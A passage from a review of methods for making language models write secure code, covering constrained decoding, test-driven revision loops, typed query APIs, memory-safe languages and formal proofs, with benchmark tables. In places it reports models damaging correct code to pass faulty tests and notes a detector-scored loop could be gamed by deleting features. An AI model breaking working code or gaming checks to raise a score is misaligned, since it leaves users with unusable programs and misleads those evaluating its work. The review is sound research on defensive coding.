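| Model | Works: no rules | Works: rules | Works and is secure: no rules | Works and is secure: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 61.4% | 61.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
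| StarCoder2-3B | 77.6% | 70.8% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.2% | 72.2% | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 81.7% | 69.8% | 49.0% | 60.9% |

The rules improved the joint score of all four models, but three of them wrote noticeably less working code. The later re-evaluation by Dai and colleagues had mixed results. Constrained beam sampling also requires someone to write the rules for each task, and that person must know in advance what flaw to expect.

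It can also be hard to tell whether an unfinished program is secure, because code that hasn't checked the user's input may do so on the next line. Fu and colleagues therefore also tried a method that adjusts all the tokens of a program together. With StarCoder2-3B, two thirds of the working programs were secure, a larger share than with constrained beam sampling, but only 46% of all the programs worked.

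A model could also go back and correct what it has written. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) describes Stream of Revision, in which the output can include edits to earlier code. In the lookup example, the model could delete the quotation mark and the plus sign instead of continuing after them. The paper reports that the method substantially improved security on CyberSecEval 2 while preserving functionality.

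### Checking and revising a draft

Revising a complete draft is simpler, because tools can run it. SCGAgent, by Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025), works like this:

1. The model writes a program and a set of unit tests for it.
2. The model predicts which CWEs might apply, and software looks up guidelines that security experts wrote for them. One guideline for C is to convert text to numbers with `strtol` instead of `atoi`.
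3. The model revises the program to follow each relevant guideline in turn.
4. After each revision, the software runs the tests. If any fail, the model decides whether the code or the tests are at fault and rewrites whichever it blames.

The guidelines are deliberately restrictive. A careful programmer can use `atoi` safely, but Saul and colleagues would rather have the model always use the safer function than judge each case.

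They tested SCGAgent on CWEval's 31 C tasks. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, with parts of the method removed or improved:

| Version | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 87.1% | 60.6% |
| Descriptions of the predicted CWEs | 87.1% | 59.1% |
| Guidelines, no tests | 80.6% | 69.9% |
| Guidelines and tests, revising only the code | 72.0% | 63.4% |
| Guidelines and tests, revising either (SCGAgent) | 85.2% | 75.5% |
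| SCGAgent with the correct CWEs and the benchmark's functional tests | 95.7% | 84.9% |

At first, some of the model's own tests looked for the program in the wrong place and others enforced requirements that weren't in the task, so the model damaged good code to make them pass. Letting the model replace faulty tests solved most of the problem. In one task, the model's first security check rejected some valid user IDs. After a test failed, the model changed the check to also allow full stops, tildes and @ signs.

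Describing the CWEs didn't help here, although naming them worked well in BRACE. One reason may be that Sonnet 3.7's predictions included the correct CWE only 45% of the time.

SCGAgent also didn't work for every model. GPT-4o scored 56.1% with it and 63.9% with a plain reminder to write secure code, and o4-mini scored 69.7% and 74.8%. Saul and colleagues attribute this to poorer unit tests. There were only 31 tasks, so each accounts for about three points, but the results suggest that how well a revision loop works depends on the quality of its checks.

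Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, measured the gain from each round of revision. Five open models wrote programs for 1,404 requests in eight languages. After each round, CyberSecEval's rule-based detector listed the flaws it found, and the model tried to fix them.

| Round | Judged secure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 70.7% | |
| 1 | 76.7% | +6.0 points |
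| 2 | 78.4% | +1.7 points |
| 3 | 79.4% | +1.0 point |

Each gain is the share of programs that went from insecure to secure, minus the share that went from secure to insecure. By the third round, about 1% to 2% of programs were becoming insecure again. Datta and colleagues recommend revising every program once and then revising only those that still fail, which would avoid breaking programs that already pass.

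The same detector supplied both the feedback and the score, and nobody tested whether the programs worked, so a model that deleted the risky feature would have improved its score. *SoK* measured both security and function when GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticised and revised its own code on CWEval. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. In one task, the model switched to a stronger encryption mode, and the function that had to decrypt the data could no longer read it. FALCON's repair loop, which attacks each draft, raised the joint score for security and function on the same benchmark.

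### Removing the insecure option

A development team can also supply a library that makes insecure code hard to write. Python has a type called `LiteralString` for text that comes from the program's own source code, as opposed to text that arrives while the program runs. The team could require all database access to go through a function like this:

```python
def query(db, sql: LiteralString, values: tuple = ()):
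    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute(sql, values)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

If the lookup function declares `name` as ordinary text, a type checker that supports `LiteralString` will reject string joining, f-strings and hand-written escaping, since all three put the visitor's text into the query. It will accept the parameterised query, and also this way of sorting users:

```python
COLUMNS: dict[str, LiteralString] = {"name": "name", "id": "id"}

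def sorted_users(db, column: str):
    return query(db, "SELECT id, name FROM users ORDER BY " + COLUMNS[column])
```

The visitor's text only selects one of two strings written in the source code. The type checker accepts the plus sign because it checks where the text came from. This check is closer to the real security rule than a list of forbidden phrases is.

Python doesn't enforce types when a program runs, so the team still has to refuse code that fails the type check. It also has to stop the model from calling `db.cursor()` directly. Even then, the misquoted placeholder would get through, because it is part of the source code.

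Memory-safe languages remove a different group of flaws. The C function `read_item` from earlier reads other parts of memory if its index is too large. An equivalent function in ordinary Rust stops the program with an error instead, which can still interrupt a service but doesn't leak data. Rust lets programmers bypass some of its protections in code marked `unsafe`, and it doesn't prevent SQL injection or weak encryption keys.

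In Datta and colleagues' study, an average of 72.5% of first drafts in Rust were secure, compared with 61.2% in C, 75.6% in C++ and 84.9% in Python. The requests and detection rules differ between languages, so these figures don't measure the effect of the language. But more than a quarter of the Rust drafts were insecure, so choosing a memory-safe language isn't enough to make generated code secure.

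### What a proof settles

A proof can cover every possible input. The developer writes the requirement as a formula, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. For the lookup, the formula might be:

for every table *T* and every text *n*, find_user(*T*, *n*) = the rows of *T* whose name is *n*

The hostile name `' OR 'a'='a` is one of the texts that *n* can stand for. String joining returns the wrong rows for it, so no valid proof can show that string joining is correct, however rare such names are in normal use. The parameterised query, the ORM version and the program that filters in Python share little code, but each could have a proof. The proof also needs a description of how the database parses queries. If that description has the wrong setting for backslashes, the hand-written escaping routine could have a valid proof of correctness and still leave the real server vulnerable.

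A formula guarantees only the properties it includes. The formula above doesn't require the table to stay unchanged, so a function that returns the right rows but also deletes everything in the table would satisfy it. Nor does it restrict who may look up a user or how long the lookup may take. A proof that a function returns a valid RSA key of at least 2,048 bits would likewise hold for the version that uses predictable random numbers.

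*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a thesis on program synthesis, gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compiled programs behave as their source code specifies. Source code that allows SQL injection will therefore still allow it after compilation. The thesis adds that writing a complete specification is often at least as hard as writing the code. That problem remains even if an AI system writes the proof, because someone still has to decide what to prove.

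Some researchers now apply formal specifications during generation. *AGDecode* (2026) translates rules about a program's meaning into constraints, and a solver checks whether the unfinished program can still be completed correctly. Checking only at regular boundaries in the program keeps the extra computation modest. If the specification tracked where text comes from, this approach could in principle reject `+ str(name)` as well as `+ name`. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) proposes using richer grammars to produce code that is secure by construction.

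### How the approaches compare

*SoK* divides methods for secure code generation into four families. It tested examples from three of them:

| Family | When it acts | What it needs | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and retrieved examples | before generation | relevant advice, rules or examples | security reminder, self-criticism |
| Training | before the model is used | access to weights, and pairs or rewards | SafeCoder, PurpCode |
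| Constrained generation | during generation | control over token choice, and rules that tokens can express | none |
| Feedback and agents | after a first draft | tests, analysers or other tools, and more computation | Codex agent |

The review generated one program for every CWEval and BaxBench task. This table shows the results:

| Model and method | CWEval: works | CWEval: works and is secure | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: works and is secure |
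|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| with a security reminder | 68.1% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| with self-criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| with SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| with PurpCode | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| with a security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| with self-criticism | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
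| as a Codex agent | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

The security reminder helped the stronger model much more, perhaps because that model was better able to act on it. The agent could read files and run commands while it worked, but it didn't receive the results of the security tests. The review attributes the agent's high scores to better software construction, since the agent had no additional security knowledge.

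The training methods were tested only on Qwen and the agent only on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so we can't tell from the table which would help the same model more. The table doesn't include constrained decoding, so the evidence for constrained beam sampling still comes mainly from tests that used static analysers and models released by 2024.
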